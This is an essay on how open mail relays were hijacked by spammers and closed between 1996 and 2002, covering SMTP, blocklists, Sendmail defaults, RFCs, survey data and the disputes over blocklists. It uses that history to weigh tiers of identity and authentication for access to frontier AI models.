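# Closing open mail relays as a precedent for restricting anonymous access to frontier AI models

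## How open mail relays worked and what open access to an AI model means

An open mail relay is a mail server that accepts a message from anyone and forwards it to anyone. Until the late 1990s, most mail servers worked this way. Then spammers began sending bulk advertising through other people's servers, and within about five years most operators had switched to closed relays, which forward outbound mail only for the operator's own or authorized users.

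Companies that run large AI models face a decision similar to the one mail operators faced. The model runs on the provider's computers, people send it text over the Internet, and the provider decides what they must show before the model answers. Some services require nothing, most require an account, and a few providers now require proof of identity or of a legitimate purpose before giving access to their most capable models. Whether the closing of mail relays can guide AI providers in controlling access depends largely on exactly what the mail operators closed, and to whom.

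### One message, command by command

Mail servers use SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol) to pass messages to one another. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) defined it and was published as RFC 821, one of the numbered "Requests for Comments" in which Internet engineers publish their standards. The calling machine sends a short command and waits for a reply that begins with a three-digit code. A code starting with 2 means the command was accepted, and one starting with 5 means it was permanently rejected.

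One of Postel's examples involves three machines. A user called JQP at the host MIT-AI writes to Jones at the host BBN-VAX, and the message travels by way of a third host, USC-ISIE, where neither of them has an address. MIT-AI connects to USC-ISIE, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. USC-ISIE opens with code 220 and its own name. MIT-AI answers with the greeting, `HELO MIT-AI.ARPA`, which gives the caller's name. USC-ISIE replies 250, the code for "OK".
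2. MIT-AI sends `MAIL FROM:<JQP@MIT-AI.ARPA>`, the address to which any notice of failure will go. The reply is 250.
3. MIT-AI sends `RCPT TO:<@USC-ISIE.ARPA:Jones@BBN-VAX.ARPA>`, which names the recipient and the route (through USC-ISIE, then on to BBN-VAX). The reply is again 250. A caller can repeat this command for many recipients and still send the text only once.
4. MIT-AI sends `DATA`, gets code 354 as a go-ahead, and transmits the message, ending with a line that holds only a period. With a last 250, USC-ISIE takes responsibility for delivery.

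USC-ISIE then becomes the caller. It adds a line at the top of the message that records where the message came from, then connects to BBN-VAX and goes through the same steps.

### Why servers forwarded mail for strangers

The third step would seem odd to an administrator today, because USC-ISIE accepted the message even though it had nothing to do with JQP or Jones. Postel called relaying an important feature of SMTP because mail in 1982 had to cross between networks that ran on different transport systems, and a machine attached to two of them could carry a message from one to the other.

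The Internet was also tiny, with 235 hosts in May 1982 and 562 in August 1983 (Lottor, 1992, *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*). At that size the participants could all recognize each other, as Strauser (2005) points out in *History of SMTP*, and the connections between them were slow and unreliable. Mail could still get through because of store-and-forward delivery, in which each server receives the whole message before sending it to the next. Each additional server willing to relay gave a message another chance of arriving. Strauser describes administrators who relayed mail for their peers and expected the same in return. *Open Relays and Mail Sinks*, an article from the email consultancy Word to the Wise, describes lending your server to people nearby as ordinary good manners for the period. *The return of the open relays* (2013), from Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, gives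 a motive that lasted into the 1990s, which was to keep users' mail moving when their local server was down.

Postel let servers accept or reject relay requests. A server that did not relay at all could answer `RCPT TO` with 550, the same code it would use for an unknown mailbox. The standards then moved toward more forwarding. In *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (1989), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards, discouraged senders from specifying a message's route. But a host that received such a route was supposed to try to deliver the message onward before replying with a 550. The IETF also forbade servers to reject a message because the caller's `HELO` name failed a check. It suggested adding a note to the message header, which might help people trace "illicit mail sources" later.

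By January 1992 Lottor had counted 727,000 hosts, and considered that a minimum. Administrators could no longer all know one another. The domain name system, the directory that translates names into machine addresses, had given most senders a direct route to most recipients. In *Third-Party Mail Relay*, a guide for administrators in trouble over their relays, the hospital security officer Kring (2000) states flatly that nobody needed third-party relaying any more and that many administrators had never turned it off. Most of the reasons for keeping relays open had therefore probably lapsed before anyone had to close them. That made closing them less disruptive than it would have been in 1982, an advantage that would not apply to restricting a service strangers still have good reasons to use.

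### What a closed relay refuses

A closed relay, like an open one, can accept a stranger's greeting and `MAIL FROM` command. It then rejects `RCPT TO` with a 550 error, before the stranger can send the message text. It refuses at this step because the decision depends on both the connecting machine and the mail's destination, and `RCPT TO` is the first command to give the destination. The documentation for Sendmail, a mail server program, reproduces a log of one such refusal. A machine on AOL's network tried to send a message to an AOL mailbox through somebody else's server. Neither the machine nor the mailbox was local to that server, so it replied "Relaying denied", and the log shows a message of size zero with zero recipients.

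Postfix, another such program, waits until `RCPT TO` to reject a caller, even when the reason is the caller's name or address. It waits because some calling programs reconnect in an endless loop after an early refusal, and because the delay lets the server log whose mail it turned away.

The rule itself fits in four cells:

| | Recipient has a mailbox on this server | Recipient is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
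| Caller is one of the server's own or authorized users | Accept | Accept and forward |
| Caller is a stranger | Accept | Closed relay: refuse. Open relay: accept and forward |

Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, wrote the rule as a short procedure. If the recipient's domain is one the server handles, accept. Otherwise, if the caller is on the authorized list, accept. Otherwise refuse. Open and closed relays differ in the bottom right cell only, and a 1997 definition that Kring quotes describes exactly that cell: mail in which neither the originator nor the receiver is a local user. (An "OK" at `RCPT TO` does not settle that a server is an open relay. Word to the Wise notes that some special-purpose servers accept mail from almost anyone and then discard it, so the only sound test is to send a message through and see whether it arrives.)

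A stranger can still write to any user of a closed relay without authenticating (bottom left cell). *Email Submission Operations* (Hutzler, Crocker and colleagues, 2007), a statement of best practice for mail operators, describes Internet mail as a system that works without prior arrangement or sender authentication. It recommends that operators separate unauthenticated mail for local users, which is normal, from mail that can go anywhere, which needs an authenticated sender. Closing the relays stopped strangers from sending mail through a third party's machine, but it did not end unauthenticated email.

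A mail server cannot identify its own users by what the caller claims. Lindberg graded the evidence available in an SMTP session and found the `HELO` name and the `MAIL FROM` address "easily and often forged". The recipient's address is at least intended, since the sender wants the mail to arrive. The calling machine's numerical network address (IP address) is reliable enough to act on. According to the Postfix documentation, if an administrator of an older version misplaced an exception for callers that announced themselves as "localhost.localdomain", the server became an open relay for any machine that used that name.

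That leaves two workable methods, which Spamhaus describes: the server checks the calling IP address against a trusted list, or it requires some other form of authentication, such as a password. The IP check failed for legitimate users who connected while travelling, for example from a hotel, because their address was not on the list. Sendmail (2000) announced in July of that year that its version 8.11 supported SMTP AUTH, an extension that lets users log in and then relay from any location.

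### A model endpoint and its key

A model endpoint is a network address that accepts prompts and returns an AI model's output. Programs send it requests in a fixed format, called an API (application programming interface). A typical request contains the name of the model, the prompt, settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and an API key, which is a long random string that the provider issues to an account. The provider's server checks the key first. If the key is missing or no longer valid, the server returns an error (usually code 401, roughly the web's counterpart to a 550) without running the model. If the key is valid, the server returns the model's answer and the provider charges the account for the amount of text processed.

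Providers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, have nearly always required a key for API access, so in that narrow sense there was no equivalent of an open relay to close. The closest equivalent is an open model server, a self-hosted endpoint that answers anyone on the Internet without a credential, often because whoever installed it left it reachable. These servers run models whose parameters the owner could download, so the large providers' key requirements do not apply to them.

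A model endpoint also has no equivalent of `RCPT TO`. The provider returns the answer to the caller and doesn't learn where it goes next. Mail operators could refuse mail from strangers to outside recipients, which is one cell of the table, and still let strangers write to local users. A model provider that decides on the basis of access alone can distinguish requests only by caller, so any credential it requires at an endpoint applies to harmless and harmful requests alike.

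### Authentication is not identity verification

Authentication proves that a request comes from the holder of an account or key, whoever that person is. Identity verification ties the account to a named person or organization; banks call it "know your customer", or KYC. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's technical requirements for online identity, give each its own assurance levels. In what NIST calls identity proofing, an applicant gives evidence to the organization that will issue the credential. The holder authenticates later, each time they use the credential.

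A request is unauthenticated if it carries no credential, and anonymous if the provider cannot tie it to a named person. A request can be one without being the other. Someone who opens an account under an invented name will authenticate for years and stay anonymous. A thief with a stolen API key authenticates as the customer. An office worker who sent mail from a desk on the company network in 1998 typed no password, yet the IP address may have led straight to that desk.

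With that distinction, access to a mail server or a model sorts into four levels according to what the operator knows about the user.

| Level | What the operator knows | Example from mail | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | An IP address and whatever the caller claims | Open relay | Chatbot usable without login; open model server |
| Credential without a name | The same account is calling again | Closed relay with passwords | Paid API, in most cases |
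| Verified identity | Which person or organization holds the account | Outside the relay rule | API account after an identity check |
| Vetted purpose | Who the user is and what the user intends to do | None | Restricted model for approved users |

Some of these placements are rough. A chatbot without a login belongs beside the open relay because neither asks for a credential, but the chatbot's provider can still cap the number of messages, offer visitors a weaker model and filter their requests. Most open relays of the mid-1990s had no comparable limits. A paid API sits near the top of its level because a bank has checked the name on the customer's card, although the provider usually has not, and some customers use prepaid or borrowed cards. A restricted model normally also requires the checks from the lower levels, since a provider can hardly judge a user's stated purpose without knowing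 who the user is. Providers that tie particular models or permissions to particular levels create access tiers.

Closing the relays moved outbound mail from the first level to the second. Hutzler and colleagues, writing after the change was largely complete, said that operators must authenticate users who submit mail through the standard submission port, confirm that the account has permission based on an existing relationship, and not relay unauthenticated messages to other domains. Operators should also be able to trace a message to the account that sent it for a reasonable time afterwards; they note that problems often surface as much as a week later. They do not require operators to check passports, company registers or legal names. Employers and Internet providers generally knew their users' names anyway, from the payroll or the monthly bill, but a webmail company that gave an account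 to anyone who picked a username and password could meet the same standard. Frontier API providers have required about that much from the start. Requiring the key's holder to prove a legal identity as well belongs to the third level, and closing the relays is not a precedent for that.

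## 1996 to 2002: spammers exploit the relays and operators close them

In the mid-1990s, spammers could generally use their own mail servers. Cyber Promotions, founded by Sanford Wallace, sent bulk advertising from its own machines and relied on its Internet provider's reluctance to disconnect it. Spamhaus counts it as the first company to spam on a massive scale, around 1997. When administrators around the world began refusing mail from its IP addresses, Cyber Promotions started sending through other people's servers. Many were available because most mail servers were still open relays.

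### What a hijacked relay cost its owner

Mail sent through a relay arrives from the relay's IP address, so a block on the spammer's own addresses does not catch it. In May 1997, Sarna (1997) described this problem in *Mail AutoResponder*, a post to a mailing list for users of the NetBSD operating system. Sarna had blocked Cyber Promotions at the firewall, but the company sometimes used "innocent parties as forwarders". Rules against the domain names in the company's mail helped in those cases, but the company kept getting new names, and Sarna had already collected more than 300. Lewis (1997) reported in *spam and CIDR blocks* that by September, mail originating at Cyber Promotions was arriving through unrelated sites all over the world.

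The relay also carried most of the sending load, since it made and delivered a copy for every recipient the caller named. RIPE, the forum of European network operators, described this as "amplifying" email in a good-practice document that calls open relaying "quite improper". RIPE added that a badly configured relay could hide the mail's origin, or at least mislead people with little skill in tracing it.

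According to Spamhaus, Cyber Promotions pushed many thousands of messages through each hijacked server, often until the Internet connection had no room for the owner's mail. In November 1997 a British provider lost a mail server this way. Simcoe (1997), in *Urgent, being used as spam relay Please Help!*, explained that backup systems had kept the service running, but that neither Simcoe nor the company's software suppliers knew how to stop it from happening again. Stoddard (1997), in *Who Are The Good Guys?*, described finding a stranger's server relaying thousands of messages off one of his provider's machines at two o'clock on a Saturday night, despite his filters against Cyber Promotions and other known spammers. The network the mail came from had staff only during office hours.

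Over a weekend in May 1997, a spammer used a server at Graphnet, a network company in New Jersey, to relay spam. The recipients complained to Graphnet because its server was the one they could see. In *We've been hit by the spammers, please have mercy*, Hudes (1997) told other North American network operators that Graphnet's small staff was at its limit, that the flood of complaints was making things worse, and that the company had believed its mail software could not carry mail for outsiders. Hudes also begged them not to "blackhole" Graphnet (drop all traffic from its network).

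The next day Hudes posted a correction. The spammer had used another machine that happened to answer to the name graphnet.com, not Graphnet's official mail server. A firewall rule closed that relay, and the spammer eventually moved on. The official server was also vulnerable, but Graphnet had to wait for its software supplier to provide a fix. The unofficial machine matters for estimating how many relays were open.

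Other spammers copied the method. In March 1998 the provider EarthLink won a $2 million consent judgment against Cyber Promotions, whose website seemed to be down by then (Internet News, *EarthLink Wins $2 Million Judgment Against Cyber Promotions*, 1998). Nobody had a good measure of how much spam went through relays. In *Getting open smtp servers fixed*, a RIPE discussion from September 1998, one administrator wrote that most of the spam he received came through open relays, while another wrote that most of his came directly from dial-up accounts.

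### Looking up a caller in a blocklist

Administrators who wanted to refuse mail from hijacked relays needed to know which servers had been hijacked, but these changed daily and private lists like Sarna's could not keep up. A blocklist is a published list of server addresses from which other servers may refuse mail, so one person's discovery of a hijacked relay protects everyone who uses the list.

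*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) traces the best-known blacklist to 1997, when the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise misbehaved. They first distributed it to routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. Routers that used the list dropped all traffic from listed addresses, not just mail. The list became known as the Real-time Blackhole List, and the organization behind it as MAPS, the Mail Abuse Prevention System.

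Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie, thought that dropping all traffic was excessive when refusing mail would be enough. According to *History Question* (Vixie, 2008), Ziegast converted the router list into domain name system (DNS) entries on October 3, 1997, while tidying the company's mail configuration. A four-line rule then let Sendmail look up connecting computers in DNS. Vixie had co-written a book on Sendmail but had not known that the program could do this.

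The method is still in use, and Levine's standard example shows one lookup:

1. A machine with the IP address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server. The server's administrator has chosen to consult a blocklist called bad.example.com.
2. The server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the list, which gives `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. (Domain names put the most specific part first and IP addresses put it last, hence the reversal.)
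3. The server asks DNS for the address that belongs to this name, exactly as it would for any other name.
4. If the list contains the machine, the reply is `127.0.0.2`. By convention this means "listed", and the server must not treat it as a real address. If the list does not contain the machine, DNS reports that there is no such name.
5. On a positive reply the server usually rejects the connection. It can also fetch a text entry that gives the reason for the listing and pass it to the caller in the error message.

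Mail servers already made DNS lookups, so an administrator could adopt a blocklist by adding a few lines of configuration. Each server kept recent answers in a local cache, which reduced the load on the list's own servers. The list's operator could add or remove an address without any action by the list's users.

The MAPS list covered spammers and other offenders. Separate lists soon appeared for open relays in particular, among them ORBS, ORDB and MAPS's own RSS. According to Spamhaus, these lists added a server after somebody had observed spam coming through it and a test had then confirmed that it relayed. Running such a list did not block anything. Each receiving administrator decided whether to consult it, and in doing so handed part of the server's management to whoever ran the list, as Levine warns. (That arrangement later led to lawsuits and to wrongful blocking.)

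### The owner's own mail bounces

Asking owners to close their relays had not worked very well. In February 1998, members of a RIPE mailing list considered writing to the administrators of open servers. One member, Piet Beertema, said he had tried this, but most administrators did not react and some messages bounced, even though he had used the contact address that each domain published (Beertema, Martin and Stumpf, 1998, *IMC Update for February, 1998*).

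An administrator might ignore such a letter because an open relay did its owner no harm until a spammer found it, and even then much of the burden fell on the recipients. Lindberg estimated that a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one provider would take up 100 megabytes of that provider's disk space. Forty such mailings would fill a 4-gigabyte disk, which was state of the art in 1999.

A listing changed this because spam and the owner's legitimate mail left the relay from the same IP address. A receiving server that consulted the blocklist refused both, and the rejected legitimate mail got the owner's attention. Lindberg had already argued that relays should be closed because nobody could block the spam from an open relay without blocking honest mail too. According to Spamhaus, the lists usually picked up a relay automatically after a spam run began, and the owner's users then found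 that recipients were rejecting their mail. The owner upgraded or reconfigured the software and asked the list to remove the address.

The pressure could even reach an administrator whose own server was closed. In September 1999, one complained to the North American operators' list that a relay blocklist called IMRSS had listed a server that was not an open relay, and that several regular correspondents had telephoned about it. Haug (1999) replied that the server probably relayed mail for open relays on the same network, and named four. A spammer could send mail to one of those four, which could then pass it on through the closed server if that server trusted machines on its own network.

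Lindberg was uneasy about blocking relays, whose owners were victims too, and warned that it might make Internet mail less reliable in the long run. Still, blocklists gave thousands of administrators who had no authority over one another a way to penalize the owners of open relays. They worked because a mail server is of little use unless other servers accept its mail. An open model server doesn't depend on its peers in this way, because it sends its answers directly to the caller, with no second server in between to refuse them.

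### Sendmail ships closed

Many owners, including Simcoe, wanted to close their relays but could not work out how. In a February 1998 mailing list post, Meyer quoted a consultant whose client's server was already on a spammer's list of usable relays. The consultant had installed the latest version of Sendmail the weekend before and added the rules that prevent relaying, but he had to remove them because they broke the client's regular mail. He planned to try again the following weekend. According to Spamhaus, the only remedy for some other mail programs was an unofficial patch that administrators were reluctant to install.

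Sendmail's developers addressed this in version 8.9, which they announced in March 1998 as "The Spam Control Release". Some of its controls were new, and others were repackaged from version 8.8, where they had been difficult to configure. Metheringham (1998), in *Announcing... Sendmail 8.9*, passed the announcement on to users of Exim, a rival program, with a sour remark about vaporware. Version 8.9 was released on May 19, 1998, according to Sendmail's *8.9.0 Release Notes* (1998).

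The important change was to Sendmail's default. Up to version 8.8, Sendmail relayed mail for strangers unless the administrator stopped it. From version 8.9 on, it refused unless the administrator allowed it, according to O'Reilly's *Relaying*, part of a reference book on the program. Administrators could still permit relaying for their organization's own domain with one setting, or for particular hosts and networks by listing them in a small database. New installations were now closed to strangers even if the administrator had never heard of open relays, but servers that nobody upgraded kept the old default.

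Some evidence that the choice of software mattered comes from Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the mail program qmail. Bernstein (2001), in *Spamming*, took the number of servers running each program in the ORDB relay blocklist and divided it by the number running that program on the whole Internet. The results have no natural unit, so only the comparison between programs means anything:

| Mail software | Listed relays relative to servers in use |
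|---|---|
| Microsoft products | 178 |
| IMail | 128 |
| Sendmail | 52 |
| Exim | 23 |
| NTMail | 18 |
| Postfix | 15 |
| qmail | 10 |
| smap | 8 |

A server running Microsoft's software was about 18 times as likely to be on the list as one running qmail. Bernstein was defending his own program in an argument about which was safest, and administrators who chose qmail in 2001 were probably more attentive than average, so defaults may not explain the whole gap. Sendmail fell in the middle, which is consistent with a mixture of old installations that relayed for anyone and newer ones that did not, though the figures do not separate the versions.

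### New standards for relaying, logging in and sending

The IETF's 1989 requirements called for hosts to try to deliver mail they received that was addressed elsewhere. The IETF changed its position in the winter of 1998 to 1999, publishing three documents in four months.

Lindberg's recommendations, published as RFC 2505 in February 1999, grew out of discussions among Swedish Internet providers and universities. They were written for developers of mail software. A mail server had to be able to refuse unauthorized relaying and to record enough about each connecting machine, including its IP address, to trace the message later. Operators could decide whether to turn the refusal on. Lindberg expected that once relays were closed, spammers would have to send from their own machines, where others could block them or take them to court. Both were hard while a spammer in the United States could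 reach American recipients through a relay in Sweden.

Lindberg wrote that even if 99% of servers refused to relay from the first day, spammers would find the other 1% or connect directly to every recipient's server, at a higher cost to themselves. His own university, Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, ran a central server that held mail for its departments when their own servers were down, so it had to accept mail for them from strangers. Spammers learned to send everything through the central server, which hid their addresses from the departments' filters. Chalmers kept the backup service and refused it only to the networks that abused it, using a temporary error code so that a mistake would delay legitimate mail without losing it.

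*SMTP Service Extension for Authentication* (Myers, 1999), published in March as RFC 2554, defined the login that let traveling users send mail through a closed relay. In its example, the client greets the server with `EHLO`, a newer form of `HELO` that makes the server list the extensions it supports. The list includes `AUTH` and the available login methods. The client picks CRAM-MD5, and the server sends code 334 with a challenge, a string that changes each time. The client combines the challenge with the user's password and returns the result, so the password never crosses the network. If the result is right, the server accepts the login with code 235.

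Lindberg's relay rule then needed one more line, accepting mail for any destination if the caller had logged in. Myers wrote that the login authenticated the act of submitting a message, not the authorship of its contents. Adoption was slow, and in November 2001 Leverich (2001), who ran a software company, was still asking on a mailing list whether the mail server on IBM's AS/400 business computers supported such logins.

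The third document addressed a problem in SMTP itself. A mail server received its users' outgoing mail and strangers' incoming mail on the same port, port 25 (a port is a numbered entry point on a machine), and had to tell them apart. *Message Submission* (Gellens and Klensin, 1998), published as RFC 2476 in December 1998, reserved port 587 for mail that users submit for sending. An operator could then require a login on port 587 and refuse to relay mail for outsiders on port 25. According to a later version, *Message Submission for Mail* (Gellens and Klensin, 2011), the split let each service follow its own rules on security and policy. The 1998 version listed authentication among the optional actions, and Hutzler and colleagues made it a requirement for operators in 2007.

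### How many relays stayed open

Guesses at the share of open servers varied widely until the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, began to test them. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports five rounds of tests between January 1998 and August 2002. For each round, Hoffman extracted the domains from the addresses on the consortium's mailing lists, looked up each domain's preferred incoming mail server in DNS, and picked 500 of these servers at random.

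His program then connected to each server on port 25 and, as a spammer would, tried to send a short message through it to an outside address that Hoffman controlled. He counted a server as open only if the message arrived, which was a stricter test than checking the reply codes. In August 2002, 454 of the 500 servers refused at `RCPT TO` and 16 accepted the whole message, but only two delivered it.

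| Round | Refused at `RCPT TO` | Accepted the whole message | Delivered it (open relays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 36.4% | 57.6% | 51.8% (259 servers) |
| July 1998 | 52.0% | 40.6% | 36.4% (182) |
| July 1999 | 71.0% | 23.2% | 17.6% (88) |
| January 2001 | 81.4% | 11.0% | 6.4% (32) |
| August 2002 | 90.8% | 3.2% | under 1% (2) |

About 5 to 7% of the servers in each round could not be reached, and Hoffman included them in the total. If he had counted only the servers that answered, the first figure would have been 55%.

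Open relays also seem to have declined among British companies. According to an undated news summary on LinuxSecurity, the security firm NTA Monitor found that 91% of the corporate mail servers it tested in 1997 were open to relaying, compared with only 1% in a later survey. The summary omits how many servers NTA Monitor tested and how it chose them, so the results only weakly support Hoffman's findings.

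Spamhaus reports that the number of active open relays kept growing through 2001, was between 200,000 and 250,000 in 2002, and only then began to fall. By contrast, Hoffman's open share had already fallen by almost 90% by January 2001.

The growth of the Internet could explain part of this, since a smaller share of a larger total can be a larger number, but it cannot explain all of it. If the 0.4% of official mail servers that were open in August 2002 amounted to 200,000 relays, there were 50 million official mail servers. The 0.4% comes from only two servers out of 500, so the true share could have been as high as about 1.4%, but even that would require 14 million servers.

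A better explanation comes from the RIPE discussion of February 1998, where Markus Stumpf, of a Munich Internet provider, objected that Hoffman had tested only the servers that domains officially name for their mail. Many organizations also had workstations that ran their own mail software, and Stumpf predicted that a test of every machine at one big university would find a very large number open. An administrator might close the official server and never get round to hundreds or thousands of workstations. Their users often had no training in running them, and the next software update could undo the administrator's fixes. Beertema's complaint about the survey, that 500 servers were "peanuts" next to the number in the world, was mostly beside the point, because a random sample of 500 puts the January 1998 figure within about four and a half percentage points of the true share for the domains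 it came from.

Spammers used open machines whether or not they were official mail servers. Hoffman's method misses machines like the one they used at Graphnet, and probably also the four open machines behind the closed server in Haug's reply. The relay blocklists started from spam that had arrived, so they could include any machine that had carried some. They therefore came closer to measuring what spammers could find than Hoffman's measurements of organizations' official mail servers did. It is quite possible that nearly all the official servers were closed while spammers could still find hundreds of thousands of open machines. There is also some reason to think that Hoffman's domains did better than average even among official servers, since they belonged to people on a mail industry association's lists, who, as another participant in the RIPE discussion remarked, "should really know better".

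The blocklists' totals can be too high, because a machine may stay listed long after it has closed or gone out of service. Redmond Channel Partner's *open relay database ceases as spammers evolve* (2006) reports that ORDB's total fell in late 2004 and then levelled off at about 225,000. According to Spamhaus, relays hardly mattered to spammers by then, so many of those entries were probably out of date.

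These numbers also puzzled people at the time. In May 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission was writing to operators of open relays to ask them to stop relaying. *News Article* (2003), a post to an anti-spam research list, reported this, quoted Hoffman's figure of under 1%, and asked whether open relays still mattered.

### Which measure did most

The login extension, port 587 and Lindberg's recommendations can hardly have caused most of the early fall in open relays, at least among the official servers that Hoffman tested. By July 1999, the open share of those servers had already fallen by two thirds. Myers had published the login extension only four months earlier, and Sendmail did not yet support it. Port 587 was seven months old. Lindberg's recommendations were five months old, and software writers had to act on them before any operator could benefit. These documents probably did more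 to keep relays closed afterwards, because they gave traveling users a way to send mail without an exception for whatever network they were on.

Blocklists and Sendmail's new default both came early enough to have contributed to the decline. The MAPS list was available through DNS three months before Hoffman's first round, and Sendmail 8.9 came out about two months before the second. The open share halved about every twelve months from January 1998 to January 2001, at nearly the same pace in all three intervals. It then seems to have fallen faster, but the final figure rests on two servers, too few to show by how much. If either measure had worked suddenly, the pace might have changed abruptly. But a steady decline is consistent with both, because the Sendmail default would have taken effect gradually as people upgraded or replaced their machines, and the blocklists gained users and entries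 over the same years. With 500 servers per round, chance could also easily hide a moderate change of pace.

Separating the effects of blocklists and better software would require records of which software version each server ran and whether a blocklist had named it before its owner closed the relay. Hoffman's published tables include neither. Bernstein's comparison does distinguish between programs, but it is a single snapshot and doesn't show why owners closed their relays. In the sequence Spamhaus describes, a listing gave owners a reason to close their relays, which they could then do with better software, so a single closure could depend on both.

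Blocklists and safer software defaults may have worked together less well on the forgotten workstations. A blocklist hurts owners by making their legitimate mail bounce, but the owner of a workstation that sent no outside mail of its own would lose nothing and might never learn of the listing. For these machines, the safer default in the next version of the software was probably more useful, though it took effect only once somebody installed that version.

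## 1998 to 2006: disputes over blocklists and legitimate senders

Blocklists pressured the owners of open relays by making legitimate mail bounce. Most of the senders of that mail had nothing to do with spam, and some of them objected. Several bulk mailers also objected, as did a few administrators who saw nothing wrong with running an open relay.

### A relay left open on purpose

The best known of these administrators was John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group. His server, toad.com, ran in his San Francisco home and forwarded mail for anyone. In late February 2001, a spammer used it to advertise spamming services. SpamCop, a company that forwards spam complaints and publishes a blocklist, complained to Gilmore's Internet provider, Verio, whose terms prohibited open relays. Gilmore refused to close the server, and on March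 14 Verio began blocking all outgoing mail from his network, according to *Verio gags EFF founder over spam* (Poulsen, 2001).

Gilmore's practical argument, as he told Poulsen, was that friends used toad.com when they traveled because their own providers' anti-spam rules stopped them from sending mail. This was a reasonable complaint in March 2001, because the standard for logging in to a relay was only two years old and Sendmail had supported it for only about a year. In September 2002 Bill Stewart, who carried a laptop between home, office and hotels, was still changing his mail settings for each network. His account is one of several replies to Gilmore that the journalist Declan McCullagh sent to his mailing list, Politech (McCullagh 2002, *Politech members reply to John Gilmore on spam and censorship*).

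By the end of 2006 the argument was much weaker. Spam Resource's *Blast from the past* (2006), by the creator of the relay blocklist that became MAPS's RSS, replies to Gilmore. The writer traveled constantly, connected through four providers, and sent mail from all of them by logging in to a server at Verizon Wireless or Gmail.

Gilmore also denied that relays were special. Technology Liberation Front's *Anti-spam Theater* (2008) quotes him pointing out that Internet routers also forward traffic from anyone without authenticating the sender, and asking whether those should be outlawed too. The comparison leaves out what made relays attractive to spammers. A relay could multiply a spammer's output, sometimes a thousandfold according to Poulsen, and get it past blocks on the spammer's own address, while a router normally sends on one packet for each packet it receives.

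Gilmore tried to make toad.com useless to spammers. A network operator posting as Tom (UnitedLayer) (2004) described the server as a very old, slow machine with deliberate delays and some spam filtering, and said Gilmore spent a lot of time maintaining it. Some abuse still got through. In March 2002, virus researchers found that the Yaha worm's code contained the addresses of 25 open relays, including toad.com, according to a news report that Schwartzman (2002) forwarded to Politech in *Worm uses John Gilmore's open relay at toad.com to reproduce*. Spam Resource mentions further spam sent through the server as late as 2006.

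### Who chose to refuse the mail

Defenders of blocklists answered the free speech argument by saying that nobody had to accept Gilmore's mail. In McCullagh's collection, the programmer Rik van Riel says that Gilmore is free to speak and that he himself is free not to listen. John Mozena, of the anti-spam group CAUCE, says that a mail server belongs to its owner and that a private company has no First Amendment duty to carry anyone's messages. William Allen Simpson, who ran a small network, says that carrying unwanted mail had cost him about $16,000 of his $60,000 budget, not counting the cost of handling customers' complaints, and that the relay blocklists helped to reduce this expense.

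But the administrator who refused a message was usually not the person it was addressed to. In *What to do about spam* (2002), Gilmore complains that dozens of his friends at the provider EarthLink could not receive his personal mail, and that EarthLink would not change this even when its own customers asked. He wanted each reader to run a filter that learned the reader's preferences, and was paying a programmer to develop one. Such a filter would have respected the recipient's choice, but spam would still have crossed Simpson's network before reaching it. Even Jim Warren, who agreed with Gilmore about most of this, conceded that people on bad telephone lines could spend 10 to 15 minutes a day downloading spam.

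EarthLink's customers could in principle switch to a provider that accepted Gilmore's mail, but not everyone had that option. In February 2000 a customer of the broadband provider MediaOne told the developers of the compiler GCC that his mail to one company had been vanishing for months because of a dispute between MediaOne and the relay blocklist ORBS (GCC 2000). He could not change providers because MediaOne apparently had a monopoly on broadband in his neighborhood. MediaOne had once made him upgrade his copy of Sendmail for security reasons, so he was inclined to think that ORBS should back down.

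Gilmore argued that contract terms violated antitrust law if companies with market power imposed them by blacklisting everyone who refused. According to Spam Resource, which disagrees with him, a listing on MAPS's main blocklist in 1999 could cause 30 to 40% of a sender's mail to bounce. Each receiving administrator had chosen to use the list, but a sender blocked by so many of them had little room to negotiate.

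### What counted as proof

Testing for an open relay means sending a message through somebody else's server, usually without asking. Smith recounts on Linux.com that ORBS went offline in 1998 because its service provider objected to tests that server owners had not agreed to. In December 2001 Gilmore complained that another list, ORDB, had sent three test messages with forged return addresses to his site and had no permission to relay through it. Brett Glass replied in *more on Champ.Mitchell* (2002) that the burden on Gilmore was infinitesimal. Gilmore's server forwarded mail for everybody else, so ORDB seems to have needed no further permission.

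Relay tests occasionally did damage. Ian Gulliver, a 20-year-old systems administrator in New York State, ran a relay blocklist called ORBZ. In August 2001 he warned a security mailing list that the malformed messages his scanner sent could put Lotus Domino, a mail server program, into a loop, according to The Register (2002). The maker fixed the bug in a later version, but McCullagh reported in *Spam Showdown at Battle Creek* (2002) that the city of Battle Creek, Michigan, was still using an old one. The city's mail server crashed in March 2002. The city called the police, and Gulliver received a court notice ordering him to hand over information about ORBZ.

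Gulliver closed the list at once. In his farewell message, Gulliver (2002) wrote that he had been willing to face civil suits but not the threat of jail. The city backed down about 30 hours later, according to InternetNews' *City Tells ORBZ Owner…Oops*. In a press release dated March 21, *City Settles Dispute with orbz.org* (2002), the City of Battle Creek announced that it would not pursue charges because it had found no criminal intent. Both sides had been careless, since Gulliver had known for seven months what his tests could do and the city had not installed the fix. Providers that relied on ORBZ lost it overnight, and InternetNews reports that the influx of spam nearly swamped their servers.

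ORBS got into worse trouble over listings that did not depend on a test. By 2001 it was run by Alan Brown, who owned a small Internet provider in Palmerston North, New Zealand. Brown said ORBS had first listed six mail servers at Xtra, the country's largest provider, because they were open relays. ORBS later extended the block to all of Xtra's IP addresses, Foreman reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Court order gets Xtra, Actrix off spam list*, ORBS could also add addresses by hand for reasons unrelated to relaying. Closing the six relays might not have been enough to get such a listing removed.

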